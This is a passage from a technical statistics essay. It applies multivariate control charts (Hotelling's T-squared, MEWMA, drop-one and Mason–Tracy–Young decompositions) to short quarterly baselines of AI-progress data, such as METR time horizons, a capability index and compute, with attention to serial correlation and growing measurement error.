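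Another correction is to stop updating the chart's estimates when the newest data look suspicious. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes this as a compromise between fixed estimates, which need a lot of data, and constantly updated ones, which miss small early shifts. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) tested one such rule on memoryless charts with 50 baseline observations. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation, more than 60% of the charts updated on the shifted data before they raised an alarm.

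Contaminated updates sometimes improved performance, apparently because the original estimates were so poor. But the rule is of little use for quarterly data, because with the settings its inventors proposed, the first update requires at least 34 observations, or eight and a half years of data.

A planned re-estimate once a year is more practical. If the monitor finds no sign of a change in quarters 13 to 16 and adds them to the baseline, the limit for T²/h falls from 36.0 to 25.3, and h in quarter 20 falls from 2.4 to 1.5. The joint rise needed for an even chance of an alarm in that quarter drops from 6.5 standard deviations to about 4.5. The danger is again that the added year contains the start of a change, which a chart this insensitive could easily have missed. Running charts on both the old and new baselines for a year would at least show whether their results differ.

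### Checking the baseline

All of these corrections assume that the baseline itself was in control. T-squared can test that too, but it needs a different limit, because each baseline quarter helped to determine the mean and S. For series with constant means, *Multivariate Control Charts* gives

$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{m}\,B_{\alpha;\,p/2,\,(m-p-1)/2},$$

where B is the value that a beta distribution with these two parameters exceeds with probability α. A beta variable can't exceed 1, which is why no quarter in a 12-quarter baseline can reach the chi-squared limit of 12.84. For about a 10% chance of any false alarm among the 12 quarters, the beta limit for three series is 7.6.

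With a fitted trend, the first and last quarters pull the line towards themselves more than the middle ones do. The size of this pull is the leverage,

$$\ell_i=\frac1m+\frac{(t_i-\bar t)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(t_j-\bar t)^2},$$

which ranges from 0.09 in the middle of the baseline to 0.29 at its ends. Dividing T² by 1 − ℓ<sub>i</sub> puts all the quarters on the same scale. The maximum is then 10, and the limit is 7.9. This is a demanding test. To reach 7.9, a quarter would need a T² of about 34, after adjusting for h, when measured against the other 11.

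The usual S is also bad at revealing a step within the baseline, because the step inflates S. Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic Based on the Successive Differences*, recount a striking result: when a step occurs near the middle, the chance of an alarm can fall below the false alarm rate, and it keeps falling as the step gets larger. They study an alternative estimate based on the change from each observation to the next:

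$$S_D=\frac{1}{2(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)(x_{i+1}-x_i)'.$$

A single step affects only one of the differences between successive quarters. For one series with a true variance of 1 and a step of four standard deviations halfway through 12 quarters, the ordinary variance estimate averages 5.4 and the successive-differences estimate averages 1.7. Every quarter lies about two true standard deviations from the overall mean, so its squared distance is about 0.7 with the ordinary estimate and 2.3 with the successive-differences estimate.

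The exact distribution of T² with S<sub>D</sub> is unknown. Williams and colleagues show that its maximum depends on the observation's position. With 12 quarters, the maximum ranges from 22.3 in the middle to 77.3 at either end, so each position needs its own limit. They fitted their approximate limits to baselines of 20 or more observations, so an analyst with 12 has to simulate the limits. They also note that S<sub>D</sub> is poor at finding isolated outliers, so the beta-limit check is still needed.

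Successive differences give a poor estimate of the standard deviation when a series changes in jumps. In the nine-quarter baseline of Epoch AI's index, the differences between neighbouring residuals give a standard deviation of 1.68 points, compared with 1.95 from the fitted line. The jump when GPT-4 arrived accounts for nearly four-fifths of the sum of squared differences behind the 1.68. The method also assumes that quarters are independent, which the sawtooth pattern in the residuals contradicts.

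Distribution-free checks do not assume normal noise. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) develops exact tests of this kind for baseline data and notes that most distribution-free charts of the past two decades were for the monitoring period.

Deleting a flagged quarter makes the chart less sensitive, because a shorter baseline requires a higher limit. The limit for T²/h is 36 with 12 quarters, 42 with 11 and 69 with nine. It makes sense to delete a quarter only for an identifiable reason, such as a change in how an evaluator measured the horizon, and correcting the measurement is better if possible.

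### Choosing a remedy

For three series and 12 quarters, the sum with its t limit is the best single chart for detecting a general acceleration. If equal correlations seem plausible, the disagreement chart is worth adding to detect capabilities and compute moving apart. The corrected T-squared chart is the fallback when equal correlations seem implausible.

The results in the table are for a correlation of 0.6 and, unless marked otherwise, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per quarter. The two size columns show how far each affected series must shift, in standard deviations, for the chart to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm in quarter 16.

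| Remedy | Limit | Joint rise | Index up, horizon down | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T² above 12.84 | – | – | False alarms in 19% of in-control cases in quarter 16 |
| Wider limit | T²/h above 36.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 | Misses all but very large changes |
| Wider limit, 10% chance of a false alarm in 12 quarters | T²/h above 30.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 | Holds only on average over baselines |
| Equally weighted sum | U/√h above 3.17 | 3.5 | Not detected | Sees only one direction |
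| Sum, with the rate guaranteed for 90% of baselines | U above 4.3 | 3.6 | Not detected | Sees only one direction |
| Sum and disagreement charts together | U/√h above 3.58, or disagreement/h above 16.4 | 3.9 | About 2.3 | Assumes equal correlations and standard deviations |
| Shrinkage of S | Simulated | Depends on w | Depends on w | Limit depends on the unknown correlations |
| Self-starting chart | Published limits for known parameters | Depends on the chart | Depends on the chart | Absorbs a change it doesn't catch early |
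| Baseline check | T²/(1 − ℓ) above 7.9 | – | – | Each deleted quarter raises the later limits |

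## Serial correlation and changing measurement error

The limits for a short baseline still assume that noise is independent from quarter to quarter and has constant variance. AI series violate both assumptions. Their residuals are serially correlated (or autocorrelated), meaning that each tends to resemble the one before it, and the newest measurements can be much less precise than those in the baseline.

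### Why neighbouring quarters are alike

When the best score carries over from one quarter to the next, as it did in most of the nine quarters of Epoch AI's index, its measurement error carries over too. If an evaluator overrates a model, the residual is too high in every quarter that the model has the best score.

Interpolation has a similar effect. Suppose a new best model arrives every second quarter, with independent noise of variance 1, and the analyst fills each gap with the average of the quarters on either side. Each filled-in residual has a correlation of 0.71 with its neighbours and a variance of only 0.5, which lowers the average variance in the baseline to 0.75. The newest quarter has no later release to average with, so it keeps its full variance and looks more unusual than it is.

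Some influences on AI progress also last longer than a quarter. A new generation of chips or a new training method could lift several series for a year or two. Fitting a straight line to a slightly curved trend also leaves runs of residuals with the same sign. AI releases produce steps similar to those Bersimis and colleagues describe in industry, where a process moves in stages as equipment wears and each stage can at first look like a shift in the mean.

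### What 12 dependent quarters are worth

The simplest model of serial correlation is a first-order autoregression,

$$z_t=f\,z_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where ε<sub>t</sub> is new, independent noise. The correlation is f between neighbouring quarters and f<sup>k</sup> between quarters that are k apart. This model only approximates the sawtooth in the best scores, but it shows how much information goes missing.

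Averaging removes less noise when neighbours are alike. In a long record, dependence multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 2(f + f<sup>2</sup> + …), which equals (1 + f)/(1 − f). For estimating a mean, m quarters are therefore worth

$$m\,\frac{1-f}{1+f}$$

independent ones. With f = 0.5, 12 quarters are worth 4. (The exact figure for such a short record is 4.5.) A variance depends on squared residuals, whose correlation is f<sup>2k</sup> if the noise is normal, so the formula has f<sup>2</sup> in place of f:

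$$m\,\frac{1-f^2}{1+f^2}.$$

That makes 12 quarters worth about 7.

The fitted trend is also less accurate. At f = 0.5, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.084 to 0.12 standard deviations a quarter. The line also follows some of the slow swings in the data, so the residuals around it are too small, and S averages 73% of Σ. The true variance factor for extrapolating to quarter 16 is 2.4 instead of 1.7.

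These errors compound, and by a rough calculation they give the T-squared chart a false alarm rate of about 6% in quarter 16 instead of 0.5%, even with the limit of 36.0, which already allows for a short baseline. For the one-sided sum with its t limit, the rate is about 3%.

Twelve quarters are too few to measure f. Fitting a line forces the residuals to balance out around it, so even independent quarters have an average estimated autocorrelation of −0.17. A true value of 0.5 gives an average estimate of 0.16, and the random error in either estimate is nearly 0.3. The estimate for the nine quarters of Epoch AI's index is just 0.12, even though the scores plainly repeat, because the jump at GPT-4 cancels much of the similarity within the runs of repeated scores. A low estimate therefore doesn't justify treating the quarters as independent.

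### Why charts with memory suffer more

T-squared uses one quarter's data at a time, so if the trend and Σ are known, serial correlation doesn't change the chance of a false alarm in any given quarter. It only makes false alarms cluster.

The MEWMA relies on noise cancelling from one quarter to the next, and serially correlated noise cancels slowly. In the long run, serial correlation multiplies the variance of the average by

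$$\frac{1+f(1-r)}{1-f(1-r)}.$$

With r = 0.1 and f = 0.5, the factor is 2.6. The next table shows how ignoring serial correlation affects a three-series chart when the trend and Σ are known. Both charts use the limit of 11.74, which should give a false alarm rate of 0.83%.

| Autocorrelation f | 12 quarters' worth for a mean | 12 quarters' worth for a variance | T-squared above its limit | MEWMA above its limit, long run |
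|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.83% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.83% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.83% | 45% |

An MCUSUM has the same problem. At f = 0.5, the standard deviation of a sum over many quarters is about 1.7 times what it would be if the quarters were independent. Multiplying both k and h by 1.7 would roughly restore the in-control ARL, but the chart would then suit shifts 1.7 times as large. Charts with memory are chosen mainly to catch small lasting shifts, so serial correlation removes much of their advantage.

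### What simulations found

Simulation studies seem to disagree about whether serial correlation causes more false alarms or fewer. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T^2 chart*, simulated two and three series with autocorrelations of 0, 0.3 or 0.7, and let each series depend on earlier values of the others. When they applied a chart for independent data with an intended ARL of 370 to two such series, the in-control ARL fell as the dependence grew, so false alarms became more frequent.

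Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, simulated two series with autocorrelations between −0.95 and 0.95 and estimated the covariance matrix from 500 baseline observations. Autocorrelation made false alarms rarer than intended when they used the ordinary covariance matrix S, but positive autocorrelation made them much more frequent when they estimated the matrix from successive differences.

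The difference comes from the covariance matrix. A long baseline contains both slow and fast swings, so the ordinary S is about right, and false alarms cluster, which lengthens the typical wait for the first one. Estimates from successive differences miss most of the slow swings. At f = 0.5 they give only half the true variance on average, which doubles T-squared. They are therefore also unsafe for checking an AI baseline for step changes. In the study by Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues, the chart for independent data also used a covariance that was too small.

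A 12-quarter baseline resembles the cases with too many false alarms, even with the ordinary S, because the line fitted to those quarters absorbs slow swings that will reappear later.

Even a chart with the correct covariance detects changes more slowly when the data are autocorrelated. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues tested a chart on three series, using averages of three consecutive observations as samples. They shifted each series by one standard deviation of the noise added at each step. The chart took an average of 3.1 samples to detect the shift with independent data and 35.8 with an autocorrelation of 0.7. Part of the difference arises because autocorrelation increases the total variation of a series, which makes the same shift smaller relative to that variation.

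### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to predict each quarter's residuals from the previous quarter's and chart the prediction errors. For several series, the model is a vector autoregression,

$$z_t=\Phi\,z_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where Φ is a matrix of coefficients. Those on its diagonal describe how each series depends on its own past. The others let, say, this quarter's compute affect next quarter's index. If the model is right, the errors ε<sub>t</sub> are independent, and the usual limits apply to them.

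For three series, Φ adds nine coefficients. The first baseline quarter has no predecessor, so 11 quarters remain to estimate three coefficients and two trend parameters for each series. S then has about 6 degrees of freedom instead of 10, and the T-squared limit rises from 36 to about 109, before allowing for errors in Φ. A second lag would add nine more coefficients. Assuming that the series share one f and don't affect each other reduces Φ to one coefficient, the most that 12 quarters can support.

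Charting prediction errors also makes lasting changes harder to detect. If a residual rises by d and stays there, an autoregression with f = 0.5 gives an error of d in the first quarter but d/2 from then on, because the prediction has also risen by d/2. For a lasting joint rise of two standard deviations with known parameters, T-squared on the errors has a 29% chance of raising an alarm in the first quarter and a 4% chance in each later one. On the original residuals, the chance is 18% in every quarter. Vanhatalo and Kulahci cite an earlier result by Zhang that shows the same pattern for single series: the chance of detection is better at first, but delays afterwards can be long.

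Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared charting the original data with charting prediction errors, assuming that the analyst knew the autoregression perfectly. In one case with two series, the autocorrelation was 0.7, the correlation between the new noise in the two series was 0.9, and both series shifted by one standard deviation of that noise. With samples of three observations, the chart of the original data took 95.4 samples on average to signal, and the chart of prediction errors took 227.9. The chart of the original data signaled sooner in 67.7% of simulated runs, and the chart of prediction errors in 27.4%. With samples of 15, the averages were closer, at 33.8 and 49.4.

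It is therefore better to keep the original residuals and correct their covariance. Kramer and Schmid's version of the MEWMA, which Bersimis and colleagues cite, does this for time series by measuring the same weighted average against the covariance it has under the time-series model. With one shared f, the only change is to include the extra variance from serial correlation. Each quarter's statistic then has a chi-squared distribution again, and by Nguyen and Wang's bound, the limit of 11.74 still keeps the chance of any false alarm in 12 quarters below 10%.

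The correction slows detection. In the noiseless example with a lasting shift of (1, 1, 0), the corrected MEWMA signals in quarter 17 at f = 0.5, compared with quarter six when the quarters are independent. The uncorrected chart would still signal in quarter six, but after a few years it would also be above its limit in about a fifth of in-control quarters.

Spacing observations more widely is common in factories, where data are plentiful. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues assume that the gap between samples is long enough to make them independent. Keeping only every second observation in a quarterly AI series lowers an autocorrelation of 0.5 to 0.25, but it leaves only six baseline observations. For three series with a fitted trend, the T-squared limit would then be about 1,200.

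For a 12-quarter baseline, the most practical approach is to assume a value of f, simulate the whole procedure with it, and use the higher limit that results. At f = 0.5, the limit in quarter 16 rises from 36 to roughly 120 for T²/h, and from 3.17 to about 4.8 for the one-sided sum, U/√h. A joint rise must then be about 4.5 standard deviations for the sum to have an even chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 3.5 for independent quarters. Because the data can't determine f, the monitor should report how the result changes as f varies from, say, 0 to 0.7. An alarm that disappears at f = 0.3 is weak evidence of a change in trend.

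### The newest time horizon is the noisiest

METR's confidence intervals show how measurement error can grow over time. The table converts each 95% interval into an approximate standard error by dividing its width in doublings by 3.92, the width of a 95% normal interval in standard errors. The first four rows come from METR (2026), the announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, and the last comes from Cotra.

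| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Standard error, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.44 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 0.37 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.93 |

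The error variance for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than six times that for o3. The normal approximation is also poor for Opus 4.6, since its interval extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below.

Long horizons are hard to measure because the test has few tasks that are difficult enough. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the length of the rest. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

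The same analysis shows that a few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, or by 0.7 doublings, while most other models' estimates change by no more than 10%. Better performance can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

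Recording only the best model adds an upward bias. If two models are equally capable and their measurement errors are independent, the higher of the two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. That is 0.2 doublings at o3's precision and 0.5 at Opus 4.6's, so worsening precision alone can make the horizon appear to accelerate. The real bias is probably smaller, because the models are tested on the same tasks and so share some of their errors.

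### Adding the known error to the covariance matrix

When a new measurement is noisier than the baseline measurements, a chart counts the extra noise as a departure from trend. In the three-series example, suppose one standard deviation of the horizon is half a doubling, and the baseline measurements were as precise as o3's. If the new measurement is only as precise as that of Opus 4.6, the variance of its standardised residual is 3.9 instead of 1. A three-sigma chart of the horizon alone then gives a false alarm 13% of the time. T-squared with known Σ and the limit of 12.84 gives one 20% of the time. Its rate is higher because it is also sensitive to gaps between the horizon and the value predicted from the index and compute, and the extra noise widens those gaps.

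The chart also can't show that noise caused an alarm. Vanhatalo and Kulahci cite Pan and Jarrett's finding that a T-squared chart of the errors from a vector autoregression can't distinguish a shift in the mean from a change in variability.

The correction is to add the extra error variance to the covariance matrix before inverting it. Let D<sub>new</sub> be a diagonal matrix with the measurement-error variance of each new observation, and D<sub>base</sub> the corresponding matrix of average error variances in the baseline. The statistic becomes

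$$T^2=e'\,(\Sigma+D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{base}})^{-1}\,e,$$

where e is the vector of new residuals. Subtracting D<sub>base</sub> avoids double counting, because Σ already includes the usual measurement error. All the entries must be in the same units as Σ.

In the example, the two error variances for the horizon are 0.86 and 0.14 squared doublings. Their difference is 0.73 before rounding. Dividing by the baseline variance of 0.25 gives 2.9, which the monitor adds to the horizon's entry:

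$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.6\\0.6&3.9&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariances stay the same as long as the horizon's measurement error is unrelated to errors in the other series. Suppose the new horizon is 1.5 doublings above trend, or three baseline standard deviations, while the index and compute are on trend. T² is 16.4 with the old matrix, so the chart raises an alarm, but an unremarkable 2.6 with the new one.

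The correction makes the chart much less sensitive to the horizon. A residual in that series alone must now reach 3.3 doublings to raise an alarm, up from 1.3. The one-sided sum loses less sensitivity. Its divisor rises from 2.57 to 3.08, so three residuals of +2 give U = 1.95 instead of 2.34.

When the trend and covariance matrix are estimated, hS replaces Σ. The F distribution then no longer applies exactly, so the monitor has to simulate the control limit. If precision varied within the baseline, the trend fit should also give less weight to the less precise quarters.

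A chart with memory needs the same correction for each past measurement. In the MEWMA, a noisy new horizon initially gets only a tenth of the weight. But if the same model leads for four quarters, its single measurement error enters the average four times and ends up with 34% of the weight. The monitor should treat those four errors as one, not as four independent errors.

The published standard errors are approximate. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widens the intervals by 14%, which would raise the standard error for Opus 4.6 from 0.93 to about 1.06 doublings. But METR's intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and models tested on the same tasks share part of that error. Using the full interval therefore somewhat overstates the noise in the difference between one model and the next, at least for models of similar ability.

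Precision can improve again when the tests change. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's move from 170 tasks to 228 reduced the standard error from 0.90 doublings to 0.54. The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 may do the same for newer models, although Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of that update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If new measurements become more precise than the baseline, an unadjusted chart will raise alarms too slowly. Subtracting the difference in error variance from S would correct this in principle, but with 12 quarters of data it could leave a variance that is near zero or negative, so re-estimating the old models on the new tasks is safer.

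## Finding which series caused an alarm

A T-squared alarm doesn't show which series to investigate. Statisticians have proposed many ways to find out, and three suit a chart with only a few series. These three are closely related, and all have trouble with a change that affects every series at once.

The examples use the three series with known correlations of 0.6, in the order index, horizon, compute.

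### Removing one series at a time

Runger, Alt and Montgomery suggested the simplest check in 1996. Calculate T² for all the series, recalculate it without series i, and take the difference:

$$d_i=T^2-T^2_{(-i)}.$$

For residuals of (2, −2, 0), T² is 20. Removing the index lowers it to 6.25, a difference of 13.75, and removing the horizon has the same effect. Removing compute leaves T² at 20, a difference of 0, so the alarm must come from the index and the horizon.

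The differences don't add up to T². Here they total 27.5, because the disagreement between the index and the horizon counts once for each.

If the process is in control, each difference follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 7.88 in 0.5% of quarters. But the monitor calculates the differences only after an alarm, when large values are much more common. If a false alarm has a T² exactly at the limit of 12.84, the difference for each series still has a 22% chance of exceeding 7.88. A difference above 7.88 therefore doesn't confirm that the alarm was real. *Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic* (Lee, 2018) makes the same objection to ordinary limits and calls for new ones that allow for this selection.

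### Splitting T-squared into ordered terms

Mason, Tracy and Young published a method in 1995 whose terms do add up. For three series it is

$$T^2=T_1^2+T_{2\cdot1}^2+T_{3\cdot1,2}^2.$$

The first term is the square of the first standardised residual. The second measures how far the second series is from the value predicted from the first, and the third measures how far the third series is from the value predicted from the other two.

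In the example, the index is at +2, so the first term is 2<sup>2</sup> = 4. The horizon predicted from the index is +1.2, but the actual horizon is −2, a gap of 3.2. The variance left after the prediction is 1 − 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.64, so the second term is 3.2<sup>2</sup>/0.64 = 16. Compute is at the value predicted from the other two, so the third term is 0 and the total is 4 + 16 + 0 = 20.

Another order gives another split.

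| Order | First term | Second term | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, horizon, compute | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Index, compute, horizon | 4 | 2.25 | 13.75 |
| Horizon, index, compute | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Horizon, compute, index | 4 | 2.25 | 13.75 |
| Compute, index, horizon | 0 | 6.25 | 13.75 |
| Compute, horizon, index | 0 | 6.25 | 13.75 |

The terms change with the order of the series because each series is compared only with those before it. Compute's term is 0 when it comes last but 2.25 when it comes right after the index, because from an index of +2 alone we would expect compute to be above trend.

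With p series there are p! orders, although many of their terms coincide. The number of distinct terms is p × 2<sup>p−1</sup>, which is 12 for three series and 192 for six. Mason, Tracy and Young (1997), in *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals*, therefore recommended a search that usually needs only some of them. Lee sets out the steps:

1. Test each series by itself and set aside any whose own term exceeds its limit. Recalculate T² for the rest, and stop if it no longer signals.
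2. Otherwise, test each remaining series against each of the others. Set aside the pairs that exceed their limit and recalculate T² again.
3. If the rest still signal, move on to terms that use two predictors, then three, and so on.

In the example, the single terms are 4, 4 and 0, all below the limit of 7.88. Among the pairs, only the index and the horizon exceed the limit, with a term of 16 whichever one is conditioned on the other. Compute is below the limit on its own, so the search stops there. The result indicates that the usual relation between the index and the horizon no longer holds, but it can't be used to tell which of the two is responsible.

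Lee also applies the search to real data on five measures of water quality, with a baseline of 30 observations. One later observation had a T² of 26.1, although no single measure was unusual. The search attributed this value to the relation between acidity and phosphate after calculating 25 terms instead of 80. An older method by Murphy, which adds suspected measures one at a time until they account for most of T², attributed it to four of the five measures, as did the drop-one differences. The true cause is unknown, but an investigator would have started with two measures or four, depending on the method.

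### Comparing each series with all the others

Hawkins's method of 1991 predicts every series from all the others and standardises the gap:

$$Z_i=\frac{z_i-\hat z_i}{s_i}.$$

Here ẑ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction and s<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of its error. In the example, the prediction is 0.375 times the sum of the other two residuals, and s<sub>i</sub> is 0.74. For (2, −2, 0), the prediction for the index is −0.75 but its residual is +2, so its regression-adjusted residual is +3.7. The horizon's is −3.7 and compute's is 0.

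Up to rounding, the square of 3.7 is 13.75, the same as the drop-one difference. It is also the index's term in any order that puts the index last. Bersimis and colleagues accordingly describe the method of Runger and colleagues, Murphy's and several others as special cases of the Mason, Tracy and Young split, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Hawkins's version adds the sign, which shows whether a series is too high or too low. Each adjusted residual can also have its own chart over time, and Hawkins used a CUSUM.

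For (2, 2, −2), the adjusted residuals are +2.7, +2.7 and −4.7, which correctly identifies compute as the series out of line with the others. But the series with the largest adjusted residual in absolute value isn't always the one that left its trend. If the index and the horizon are both 2.5 standard deviations above trend and compute is exactly on trend, T² is 14.2, which raises an alarm, and the adjusted residuals are +2.1, +2.1 and −2.5. Compute has the largest, although it is the only series still on its old trend.

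Putting the series in a sensible order helps in this case. Hawkins had in mind production lines where one stage affects the next, and computing power likewise comes before the models trained with it. In the order compute, index, horizon, the terms are 0, 9.8 and 4.4. Compute is on trend, and the index is well above the level that compute predicts. One would expect this pattern from better algorithms, though the order is an assumption and does not come from the data.

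### When every series moves together

For (2, 2, 2), every drop-one difference is 0.45, because each series is close to the +1.5 that the other two predict. That quarter wouldn't raise an alarm. A quarter at (3.1, 3.1, 3.1) would, but each difference is still only about 1.1, a value it would exceed by chance in 30% of in-control quarters.

A large T² with small drop-one differences therefore suggests that the series have moved together, and the monitor should go back to the individual residuals. In the Mason, Tracy and Young search these are the single terms, and with residuals of 3.1 all three terms exceed 7.88 in the first step. Doganaksoy, Faltin and Tucker went further and ranked the series by their individual test statistics, so that the monitor knows which to check first even if none exceeds its limit.

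There is also a way to divide T² that works for shared movements. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) splits T² into contributions that add up to the total and gives each one its own limit, taken from its in-control distribution. For a vector of residuals, the contribution of series i is

$$c_i=z_i\,(\Sigma^{-1}z)_i,$$

its residual multiplied by the matching entry of Σ<sup>−1</sup>z. The next table compares these contributions with the drop-one differences.

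| Residuals | T² | Drop-one differences | Additive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 0) | 20.0 | 13.75, 13.75, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| (2, 2, −2) | 27.3 | 7.3, 7.3, 22.3 | 7.3, 7.3, 12.7 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 14.2 | 4.4, 4.4, 6.4 | 7.1, 7.1, 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 5.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 |

A series that is exactly on trend always contributes zero, so compute is no longer a possible cause of the alarm in the third row. But contributions can be negative, which is awkward to interpret. Like T² itself, they also give less weight to deviations when the series move together as their correlations predict.

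The equally weighted sum, U, has no such discount, so it is the natural statistic to look at next. The individual residuals are still needed, because residuals of (5, 1, 1) and three residuals of 2.33 both give U = 2.7, but only the second set is a joint rise. The adjusted residual for the index is 5.7 in the first case, while all three adjusted residuals are 0.8 in the second.

Principal components don't always have a physical meaning, as Bersimis and colleagues point out, although the first component in the example is the joint movement and so would seem to offer the same information. Estimating the components adds another problem, which fixed equal weights avoid. Mohd. Hashim (2014), in *Union Intersection Test in Interpreting Signal from Multivariate Control Chart*, simulated a case in which the two largest eigenvalues were close together, and the estimated first component could end up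 at almost any angle to the true one.

After an alarm from a chart with memory, the monitor should apply the diagnosis to the vector that the chart has accumulated, because the newest quarter may look ordinary. When the exact MEWMA signals in the noiseless example with a lasting shift of (1, 1, 0), the weighted average is 2.4, 2.4 and 0 in units of its own standard deviations, which shows which series have moved. The drop-one differences for the average are 4.1, 4.1 and 5.9, so the largest is again for compute, which did not shift.

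### How errors in S affect the diagnosis

These methods take all their predictions from the covariance matrix S, so errors in S can change the diagnosis as well as the number of alarms. Suppose a 12-quarter baseline gets the standard deviations right and correctly puts the correlation between index and horizon at 0.6, but puts the correlation between index and compute at 0.8 and the correlation between horizon and compute at 0.4, each off by 0.2. Errors of that size are ordinary for a baseline this short.

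| Residuals | Differences with the true matrix | Differences with the estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 0, 0) | 14.3, 2.0, 2.0 | 29.4, 7.6, 17.2 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 4.4, 4.4, 6.4 | 10.4, 0.5, 10.0 |

In the first row, the index still has the largest difference, but compute now also appears to have contributed to the alarm. In the second, the horizon now appears to have contributed almost nothing, although it is as far above trend as the index.

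Wider limits reduce the number of series wrongly identified as the cause of an alarm. Lee gives limits based on the F distribution for series with constant means. For a trend fitted to 12 quarters, the equivalent limits apply to each term divided by the variance factor h. At a rate of 0.5%, the limit rises from 7.88 to 12.8 for a single series, 15.1 for a series predicted from one other and 18.4 for a series predicted from two others.

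Even these limits are slightly too low for the conditional terms, because the formula doesn't account for predictions being less reliable when the series used to make them are far from their baseline values. With two predictors, the true rate of false flags is about 1% instead of 0.5%.

The single terms depend only on the estimated trend and variances, so errors in the estimated correlations don't affect them. When the baseline is short, it is best to look at the individual residuals first and treat the conditional terms as tentative. A monitor who has already assumed equal correlations for the chart can do the same here, which at least keeps the prediction weights stable.

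### How often the methods find the right series

Lee simulated three series with equal correlations, much like the running example, and shifted only the first. The table shows how often each method identified that series out of 1,000 observations. An observation that raised no alarm counts as a failure. The full split uses all four terms for the series, and the single term is the first step of the search.

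| Correlation | Shift (standard deviations) | Full split | Single term | Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52.4% | 41.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 87.6% | 80.6% | 41.9% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 31.9% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 88.1% | 51.5% | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 99.8% | 85.7% | 0.8% |

Murphy's method performs badly at high correlation because it tests whether the suspect series' own residual accounts for most of T². When one series moves away from a closely correlated group, most of T² comes from the difference between that series and the others, so the method keeps adding series to the suspect set.

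The figures for the full split make it look better than it is, because it has four chances to identify the right series and the simulation doesn't count the unshifted series that it also flags. At a correlation of 0.5 and a shift of three in the first series, the second series hasn't moved, but it now lies far below the value predicted from the first. With 5% limits and a known covariance matrix, the term that measures this gap would by itself flag the second series 41% of the time.

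Mohd. Hashim reviews an earlier comparison by Das and Prakash, who also used three equally correlated series with a known covariance matrix. All four methods they tested got worse as the shift got smaller. The Mason, Tracy and Young split and the ranking of individual statistics were the most dependable. In one chapter of the thesis, Mohd. Hashim describes Hawkins's method as effective when shifts go against the usual correlation, but in another as often failing in that situation. The formula supports the first account, since the adjusted residuals are 3.7 when two series move in opposite directions (2, −2, 0) and only 0.7 when all three rise together (2, 2, 2).

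Few studies measure the effect of estimating the covariance matrix. Mohd. Hashim tested this for a new method proposed in the thesis, using four series and 100 separate estimates of the matrix, each from 50 baseline observations. The method consistently found the series that had moved, but it also flagged the others too often. The same pattern appears in the (2.8, 0, 0) example, and a 12-quarter baseline would presumably make it worse.

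### Different causes with the same diagnosis

A correct diagnosis shows which series changed but not why. If the horizon is higher than expected, progress may have sped up, or the evaluator may have changed the test. If one standard deviation is half a doubling, METR's revision of its estimate for GPT-5 would by itself add 1.3 to the standardised residual. The monitor can check for a revision by looking at older models, because a revision usually changes their values too, while faster progress affects only the new ones.

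A third possibility is that the trends are intact but the correlations between the series have changed. If every correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 while the means and variances stayed the same, the T-squared chart would raise an alarm in about 5% of quarters instead of 0.5%. The diagnosis would usually show a series out of line with the others, as it does after a real split.

Only data from later quarters can distinguish these two explanations. After a lasting split, the index stays above the value that the horizon predicts. If the correlation has changed instead, the index is equally likely to be above or below that value each quarter. Five independent quarters would then all fall on the same side by chance one time in 16, so distinguishing the explanations takes more than a year.

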